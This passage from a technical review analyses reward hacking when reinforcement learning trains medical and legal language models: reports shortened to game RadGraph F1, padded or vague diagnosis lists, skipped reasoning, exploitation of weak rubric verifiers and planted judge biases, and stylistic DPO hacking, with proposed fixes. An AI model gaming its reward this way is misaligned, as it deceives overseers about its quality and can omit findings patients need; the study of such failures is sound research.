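| RadCliQ | A weighted combination of RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity, BERTScore and BLEU, designed to match radiologists' judgements; lower is better |

An F1 score balances leaving things out against adding things that are wrong. If the generated report has $g$ items, the reference has $n$ and $m$ of them match, then

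$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + n}.$$

Each metric misses some errors that a radiologist would consider serious. The 14 labels do not record which side of the body a finding is on. Researchers also often convert the labels to yes or no, so a report that rules out a finding, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), scores the same on that finding as one that calls it uncertain or never mentions it.

BLEU-4 penalises a change of side, but no more than a harmless change of wording. A 30-word report that matches the reference except for "left" instead of "right" in the middle scores about 0.91. Replacing "large" with "big" in the same place would give the same score.

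### Reports that became too short

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared four of these rewards on RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model they had already trained on chest X-rays. They applied GRPO with each reward in turn. One reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU.

| Reward | Characters per report | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
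|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 207 | 0.490 | 0.190 | 0.291 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 0.570 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 0.565 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 0.93 |
| GLEU | 209 | 0.560 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 0.92 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 0.341 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 1.20 |

Training with RadGraph F1 as the reward shortened reports by more than half and worsened every other metric in the table. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. The other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 more than training on it directly did, perhaps partly because the RadGraph reward used a stricter version of the metric than the one in the table.

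The F1 formula may explain why short reports can score higher. Suppose a reference report has six items. A short report mentions two routine ones, each with a 90% chance of matching, so its expected score is 2 × 1.8 / (2 + 6) = 0.45. A fuller report adds four less certain items, each with a 20% chance of matching, which lowers the expected score to 2 × 2.6 / (6 + 6) = 0.43. The policy therefore scores higher by leaving those four items out, even if one of them is a tumour.

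In general, an extra item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At the scores in the table, that threshold would be about 10%, and a rare finding that needs a close match could easily have a lower chance than that. A version of CheXbert F1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight fell even more steeply, from 0.305 to 0.184, which fits this explanation.

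RadGraph F1 can also score nonsense above an accurate report. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) compares a fluent, accurate report of a normal X-ray with a jumble that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion". The jumble has a RadGraph F1 of 0.75 and the fluent report 0.50. BLEU correctly ranks the fluent report higher, at 0.167 compared with 0.029 for the jumble.

When Guo and colleagues trained a model on RadGraph F1, however, it didn't end up writing like this. BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, and CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.480. Their training method may have prevented the problem. At regular intervals, the method resets the policy to the saved version with the best validation score, which combines several language metrics with RadGraph F1. If they used this method for the RadGraph run too, a version that wrote gibberish would probably have been discarded.

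### Why a clinical F1 reward worked in one study and failed in another

Rewarding the 14 diagnostic labels seems a more direct way to improve accuracy than rewarding wording, but two studies reached opposite conclusions. Guo and colleagues found that a CheXpert F1 reward consistently made training collapse early, so they chose BLEU-4 instead. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made CheXbert F1 their main reward in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* and got some of the highest scores for diagnostic accuracy. They also tried adding BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs.

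| Reward used by Lu and colleagues | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| CheXbert F1 and BLEU-2 together | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| CheXbert F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on the clinical reward alone raised F1 substantially but halved BLEU-4. Adding BLEU-2 in a second phase restored the wording without lowering F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that combining the rewards from the start forces the policy to trade accuracy for style, but the difference between 0.510 and 0.516 is too small to be strong evidence for this.

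The gain in F1 may also overstate the clinical improvement, because CheXbert supplied both the reward and the main test score. The final method also gave extra weight in training to the words that most affected CheXbert's labels. A simpler version trained on the same amount of data, without this weighting or the special selection of images, had a lower CheXbert F1 (0.502 against 0.516) but scored higher on GREEN (0.278 against 0.258) and RadGraph F1 (0.262 against 0.231). When the researchers applied the weighting to all the training data, CheXbert F1 was the same as for the final method (0.516), but GREEN was higher (0.311 against 0.258).

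The studies differed in several ways that could explain the collapse, including the labelling programs they used. Guo and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, training part of it directly and adjusting the rest through a small set of added weights. Their model had already learned from a disease classifier and started with a CheXpert F1 of 0.474. Lu and colleagues trained every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model, which started at 0.385 and so had more room to improve.

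Guo and colleagues blame the reward's high variance. CheXpert F1 often differed widely among the four reports they sampled for each X-ray, which they think made the updates unstable. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, their version of GRPO divides each report's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a wide spread does not in itself make the updates larger. Second, Lu and colleagues chose X-rays for which the starting model's diagnoses varied, which raised the average standard deviation of the rewards from 0.15 to 0.19, and training still succeeded. Lu and colleagues were more concerned about groups in which every report gets the same reward, because the policy learns nothing from them. Such groups made up 35.5% of the full data and 16.9% of their selection.

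A fragile set-up is at least as plausible a cause. Guo and colleagues also saw collapses with BLEU-4 as the reward. Without the KL penalty, rewards fell towards zero early in training, and without the regular return to the best saved version, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. They used a 16-bit number format that had made training unstable for another model in a pilot study. Running both rewards in both set-ups would show whether CheXpert F1 was the cause.

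Training without the KL penalty collapsed, but the score itself fell, so this was not reward hacking. The study is evidence that a clinical F1 reward can be hard to optimise, but not that a policy exploited it.

Using BLEU-4 as the reward raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246, which is surprising because BLEU-4 measures only wording. The gains probably occurred because a policy must reproduce many of a radiologist's findings to imitate the whole report. The gains from BERTScore and GLEU in the runs by Gundersen and colleagues fit this explanation.

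Guo and colleagues also checked how often BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 would push training in the same direction. The two metrics agreed on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average 75.6% of the time before training and 80.5% afterwards. Their agreement on the best of four reports rose from 61.9% to 78.2%. The researchers think this means good wording and correct diagnosis had become more closely linked. But agreement could also have risen because the trained policy's reports had become more alike, since identical reports tie on both metrics.

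On this evidence, rewards based on the full text of a radiologist's report seem harder to exploit than rewards for a narrow set of extracted facts. But full-text rewards can be used only where an expert has already written a good answer to every training question. Most of the evidence for them also comes from other automatic metrics, which miss some of the same errors, so clinicians' reviews of the generated reports are a better test.

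### Vague and padded diagnoses

Diagnosis looks easier to reward because each case has a known answer, but the program must still recognise that answer in free text. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 959 pathology cases. It reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, then lists up to ten possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them. A second model, acting as the verifier, decides whether the correct diagnosis is on the list. A fixed formula then sets the main part of the reward. If the correct diagnosis is in place $i$ on a list of length $n$, this part is

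$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it is zero if the diagnosis is missing. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward falls with position. Sensible test requests earn a further 0.1.

Hua and colleagues describe two ways models exploited this kind of reward. Some models added the same rare diseases to every list because a few training cases involved them. This led to absurd diagnoses, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. Others named broad categories of disease, which the verifier tended to accept as matches.

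The formula is meant to favour short lists, but it barely does when $\tau$ is 0.8, the value used for the first round of diagnosis. A correct diagnosis in first place earns 0.715 on a list of five and 0.714 on a list of ten. A correct diagnosis in sixth place earns only about 0.001, but GRPO can magnify this because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four sampled answers are otherwise equal and only one includes the correct diagnosis, in sixth place, that 0.001 counts as much as a full point would.

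The researchers added a penalty of 0.3 and two checks that trigger it. The first looks for diagnoses that do not exist or plainly contradict the true one, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. The second uses the list of similar but incorrect diagnoses supplied with the original case. If a proposed diagnosis also matches most of these, it is too vague and receives the penalty. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list, so the second check could not be used on the rest.

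Judged by three stronger models, which served as the reference, the trained model included the correct diagnosis in 64.8% of its first lists, compared with 49.6% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate worked examples. Once given test results, the trained model named the correct diagnosis 38.2% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the other model. A human expert who reviewed 50 cases found similar rates for the trained model, 68% and 34%.

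These gains do not show that the penalty worked, because the ablation study, which compares versions of the method, varied only the ranking formula and the simulated test results. With a simple formula that gave a reward of 1 for having the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, the model named 9.6 diseases on average, close to the limit of ten. With the final formula it named 7.4, and the correct diagnosis was on the list slightly more often (64.8% against 62.4%).

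The published examples suggest that the exploits survived in a milder form. One patient had a nodule on the eyelid that turned out to be Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. The trained model's first list did not include Kaposi sarcoma, and eight of its ten entries began with "metastatic". These included "metastatic tumor", which could describe almost any cancer that has spread, and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign.

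### Correct answers without the reasoning

Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of vague answers, since a program only has to compare letters. The reward can still go wrong if developers also want to see how the model reached its answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addresses two model behaviours that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, observed in medical question answering. The instructions tell the model to reason inside one marked section and answer in another.

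In one example, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the model's reasoning section is a single sentence saying that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment, and the answer section gives the matching letter. In the other, the model reasons step by step, but before the marked section begins. When the reward depends only on the final letter, skipping the reasoning earns no extra marks, but the policy has no incentive to keep it, as with the missing legal verdicts.

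Bin Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each habit:

$$R = w_b R_{\text{binary}} - w_a P_{\text{answer}} - w_s P_{\text{structural}}.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, which a model may well produce if it puts its reasoning in the wrong place.

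To calculate $P_{\text{answer}}$, a language model converts the reasoning section and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. If the section is too similar to any of these phrases, the penalty equals the similarity score. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for having too many words before the reasoning section.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking than in their baselines, with good accuracy. However, both penalties concern the form of the response. A model could avoid them and still receive full marks by writing a few plausible sentences that have nothing to do with how it chose its answer.

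## Training against model judges and preference data

When a language model judges the answers, researchers can't inspect a scoring formula, so they need a second, more trusted judge to check whether a rising score means better answers. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy against a weak verifier and against a strong one, and had a panel of three leading models grade the answers at intervals.

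### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from the collection in *RubricHub* (2026), where a language model writes the criteria, so no expert's verdict entered the reward directly.

To choose the verifiers, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's answers and compared each verdict with the majority verdict of the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

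| Share of all criteria | Agrees with panel | Accepts, panel rejects | Rejects, panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time, but the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so errors made up a large share of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave. Out of 100 criteria, it would credit roughly 18 that the panel accepted and 10 that the panel rejected. On this rough estimate, 36% of its credit was wrong before training began, compared with 18% for the strong verifier.

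### The exploitation rate

The training reward can rise because the answers improve or because the policy finds more of the verifier's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at 300 test questions every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They call a new credit incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that are incorrect:

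$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all questions and criteria. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe. This invented rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier at step 100 | Verifier at step 125 | Panel members who accept at step 125 |
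|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | met | met | 3 |
| Warns of kidney damage from the combination | 5 | not met | met | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 | not met | met | 3 |
| Recommends a kidney function test | 2 | not met | met | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 1 | met | not met | 0 |

The three new credits have a total weight of 10. The kidney warning, with a weight of 5, is the only one the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. Requiring a unanimous panel keeps the rate down. If two rejections were enough, the kidney test would also count and the rate would be 70%.

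| Exploitation rate | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training, nearly two thirds of the new credit from the weak verifier was for things the whole panel judged missing. The training reward was still rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

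The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. In medicine, the strong verifier's 15–21% and the weak verifier's starting figure of 39% are about what their ordinary mistakes would produce, but such mistakes do not explain the weak verifier's rise to 65%. The way the rate is counted may exaggerate this rise, because a criterion that loses credit and later regains it counts as new each time. Once real improvement slows, such cases could make up more of the total.

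Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from the published scores is 19%. Either way, the policy finished well above its starting point on this measure.

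### Three families of verifier error

Across the four runs, the verifier gave credit incorrectly 53,447 times. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the verifier and the panel, then wrote a sentence explaining the verifier's error. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three categories.

The examples below use real criteria with invented answers. The first criterion comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. The others come from a rubric that *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints from the same collection. That rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation.

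| Family | Share | What the criterion requires | An answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is enough | 36.0% | In pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | "Plasma volume rises in pregnancy." |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | The injury is very rare after age 7 | "It mostly affects toddlers." |
| A loose match counts as exact | 29.4% | The injury is a radial head subluxation (partial dislocation) | "It is a fracture of the radial head." |

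The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting a criterion as met when one of its required parts was missing. The grading instructions explicitly required the verifier to reject such cases, so a clearer rule would probably not have helped. The second most common error, at 21.1%, was checking only that the answer was on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this means the errors come from rubric grading in general, not from the weaknesses of one model. The classification is of little use for judging clinical danger because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave all medical content out of its sentences. Mistaking a dislocation for a fracture therefore looks the same as any other loose match.

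### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A perfect verifier would remove these errors, but it would still reward only what the rubric lists. To look for this second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric.

The judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Excluding ties, the two verdicts conflicted in this direction on 304 of 432 questions. Because the same models gave both verdicts, a weak judge cannot explain the conflict.

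Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
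| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the pattern to the rubrics' criteria. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for things an answer should include. Specific facts made up about half of the total weight, and the rest of the 90.2% was for lists of items, style, safety disclaimers and mentions of a topic. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, compared with 22.5% on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics.

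After training, the answers met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for what to avoid, down from 51.6%. Multiplied by the criteria's weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points of reward and the second subtracts less than 0.2. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4% of those listed in the rubrics, but the judges did not find the answers safer.

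The rubric on nursemaid's elbow shows how lopsided the criteria can be. The question asks only for the typical age range, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, and none penalises a false statement. An answer could tell parents to treat the elbow by pulling on the arm, the usual cause of the injury, and fail only the criterion against unrelated treatment advice.

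The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret because the trained policy's answers also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. On any given question, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The judges score by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate scores lower. Counting errors is a defensible way to grade medical advice, since one wrong dose can do harm however many true sentences surround it, but the lower score doesn't mean the policy had become less accurate sentence by sentence.

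The judges were also instructed to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may explain some of the 78.4%. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew by only two thirds, the judges preferred the original model 57% of the time, excluding ties. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes from these model judges.

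*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that rubrics miss dangerous errors. The researchers copied answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to HealthBench questions and planted one error in each copy. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

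The rubric most often gave both versions the same score. Counting ties as half a win, the sound version won 59.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question instead of 11. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians agreed unanimously that these errors mattered.

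Farrow and colleagues tested scoring without training a policy, but if a wrong dose earned the same reward as the right one, GRPO could not discourage it.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calculating the exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no outside judge. They reason that a policy that has learned the rubrics' criteria should answer in much the same way whether or not it is given the rubric.

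At each check, they give the policy a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then measure the average log-probability per token of those same answers, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it. The gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

averaged over 300 questions. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5. If later training brings the first figure to −1.1 while the second stays put, the gap is −0.3. A value closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write the rubric-guided answers unprompted. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering.

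In the weak-verifier runs, the gap narrowed for part of training, then levelled off or widened. The training reward did not reflect this change and peaked at or near the end. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Longer answers do not seem to explain this pattern, because answers grew more in the weak-verifier runs, where the gap stalled, than in the strong-verifier runs, where it kept closing.

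The practical benefit was modest because late training had lowered the panel's reward only slightly. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward peaked.

A more serious weakness is that the gap measures closeness to the rubric, which may be incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap was still closing at the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet judges without a rubric rated that checkpoint's answers below the original model's.

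### How closely the panel matches experts

The reference judgements come from a panel of models, so the panel's agreement with experts matters. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro F1 to measure that agreement against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and a similar number from science experts. The earlier HealthBench comparison of GPT-4.1 with physicians used the same measure.

| Macro F1 against experts | Medicine | Science |
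|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The figures support calling GPT-4o-mini the weaker verifier, but they do not show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts just as well. When the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B accepts, either could be wrong, so the strong verifier's exploitation rate of 15–21% in medicine probably includes some of the panel's mistakes. Each panel member also agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria, so a unanimous verdict may carry less information than three independent opinions would.

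The expert verdicts covered older GPT-4 models' answers, graded on different rubrics, so they are not direct evidence of how well the panel judges the long, criterion-packed answers that training produced. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the verifiers may share blind spots. They also ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with the random seed. Their explanation of why quality fell is correlational, because they did not retrain the policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding errors to see whether quality recovered.

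### Other models and a planted bias

Yang and colleagues, some of them also at Scale AI, saw a similar divergence with newer policy models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on the hard questions in HealthBench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. At the end of training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the reference judge did not on 41.5% of the criteria, and the reverse happened only 2.5% of the time.

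On science questions, the reference score fell much further, by about 22 points. By then every answer was hitting the length limit, so truncation could explain part of the fall, as it may have in the legal experiment that rewarded citations and word counts. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rose, but they accept that a judge whose errors changed with the policy could.

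Real judges have many biases at once, so these runs cannot show which one the policy exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing a known bias. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge model's ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a particular feature, then trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with one such bonus at a time.

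| Training reward | HealthBench score | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | – |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | – |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 91 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 | 68 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 460 |

With each bonus, the policy improved less than it otherwise would have, or not at all, and the bonus for self-praise left it worse than before training. The bonus was the only difference from the clean run, so this is stronger evidence of cause than the other studies offer. Another bonus, for a particular layout, had no such effect, apparently because the policy produced that layout too rarely to learn from the reward.

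The policy learned to exploit a planted bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was less common in good answers early in training, and the policy took hundreds of steps to adopt it. If the pattern holds more widely, a judge's bias toward professional vocabulary would be among the first that a medical or legal policy exploited, since sound answers in those fields use so much of it. However, the planted bonuses were large and obvious, and real biases may be subtler.

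### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among reasonably competent verifiers, so developers may not need to buy the most accurate one they can afford. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, another benchmark with grading rubrics, using up to 12 verifiers. Three frontier models then graded the trained Qwen3 models.

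On hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 31B agreed with the frontier models more than Gemma 4 26B did (F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76), but 8-billion-parameter policies trained against either one were equally good. Qwen3-8B's agreement was also about 0.76, but when it was trained with itself as the verifier, it scored lower than before training. Averaged over medicine, law and finance, Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best verifier. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

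A likely explanation is that GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so if the verifier wrongly credits all of them with meeting a criterion, its agreement score falls but training is unaffected.

This finding conflicts with the earlier experiments less than the title suggests. Very weak verifiers did harm training, and a cheap verifier in 2026 can be much better than GPT-4o-mini. Plesner and colleagues also singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the policies trained with it performed, so a developer could not have relied on agreement scores to find it. They scored the policies with the benchmarks' own rubrics, so any decline in qualities the rubrics omit would not show. They did not use experts as the reference, except that two specialists in rubric data reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors.

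### Preference pairs that reward style

DPO uses no verifier during training, but it can go wrong in a similar way if the preferred answers share a style. Experts' comparisons are expensive, so medical projects often treat a dataset's reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. References tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, studied how this difference affects models that answer questions about medical images.

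DPO's implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began, summed over all its tokens. Suppose the preferred answer is the reference text, "Left lung", and the rejected answer is a long sentence from the model placing the abnormality in the right lung. Training might raise the log-probability of the preferred answer by 8 by making short answers more likely, and lower the log-probability of 12 explanatory words in the rejected answer by 1 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's implicit reward is then higher by 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2. The loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the policy may be no more likely to choose "left" over "right".

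Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, rose during training. The policy's answers became shorter, approaching the length of the reference answers, but their medical accuracy stayed low. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues call this stylistic reward hacking.

They also compared how DPO and two other methods distributed reward across the words of correct chest X-ray reports. DPO gave medical terms the largest reward of the three methods in 14% of reports, where chance would be 33%. It gave the remaining words the largest reward in 36%. These percentages show how often DPO ranked first, not what share of its reward went to medical terms.

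The researchers built pairs from the model's own answers to remove the difference in style. If an answer was wrong, they had another model correct only the faulty phrase and used the corrected version as the preferred answer. If it was right, they inserted a plausible error and used the altered version as the rejected answer. They also tried pairs in which both answers had the short format of the reference answers. The table gives accuracy for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, on two sets of questions about radiology images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

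| Training pairs for DPO | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference against model's answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both in the reference format | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both in the model's own style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

Training on pairs whose answers differed in style barely changed accuracy on SLAKE's open questions and slightly lowered it on VQA-RAD's. Matching the two answers' style improved every figure, whether the researchers used the model's own style or the reference format. Pairs in the model's own style did best on SLAKE's open questions, where answers can vary more in style. On VQA-RAD, they did only slightly better than mismatched pairs, and pairs in the reference format did clearly better. The researchers attribute this to VQA-RAD's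 short answers, which leave little difference in style to remove.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for using preference pairs that differ only in medical content, but weaker evidence for sampling those pairs from the model being trained. It covers only radiology, and GPT-4o-mini both helped prepare the pairs and graded the answers.

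## Trials of changes to the reward

Researchers have tried to correct known errors in rewards by editing the weights of reward models, adding criteria to rubrics, training reward models to value refusals, checking clinical notes against the consultation and penalising long answers. Some trials tested the new reward only on fixed answers. Others used it to train a policy, but had language models rather than experts grade the policy's answers.

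### Editing out a known fault

A reward model's scalar head scores an answer by multiplying each number in the internal state $h$ by a fixed weight and adding the results, so $r = w \cdot h$. HARVE, the repair method that Liu and colleagues tested on their pairs of legal answers, changes only the weights $w$.

HARVE starts from pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the faulty answer. For each kind of fault, it subtracts the sound answer's internal state from the faulty one's, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the fault. HARVE then reduces the weight along that direction:

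$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v.$$

Before the edit, moving an answer a distance $d$ along $v$ changed its score by $d\,(w \cdot v)$. After the edit, the same move changes the score by $d\,(1-\alpha)(w \cdot v)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 therefore removes the fault's effect on the score, and a higher value makes the fault lower the score.

Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, one for legal qualifications and one for confident tone, with weights $w$ = (1, 2). A sound answer has the state (2, 1). Removing a qualification changes the state to (1.4, 1.8), so the change $v$ is (−0.6, 0.8) and $w \cdot v$ is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.

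| | Weights | Score of sound answer | Score of faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 2) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| $\alpha = 1.25$ | (1.75, 1) | 4.5 | 4.25 |

The edit halves the weight on assured tone (last row), so answers that are rightly confident also lose some of their reward.

Real internal states have thousands of numbers, and HARVE removes three or four faults at once. Because the directions for different faults overlap, it first finds a set of perpendicular directions that covers them all. Liu and colleagues used 157 pairs to find the fault directions, with an average of about nine pairs per direction and sometimes only three. They used 79 pairs to choose $\alpha$, which was between 1.1 and 2.5. For each of the eight reward models, they targeted the professional faults on which the model had done worst.

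They report that accuracy on the targeted faults rose by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. Averaging their results for the individual models gives slightly higher figures of 24.0 and 16.6 points. GRM-Llama-3.2, which had consistently preferred unhedged legal answers, improved from 46.5% to 82.9% on its four targeted faults, including hedge stripping.

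The fine-tuning runs compared with HARVE used fewer than 1,000 pairs and froze the weights that HARVE edits, so more extensive fine-tuning might have done better.

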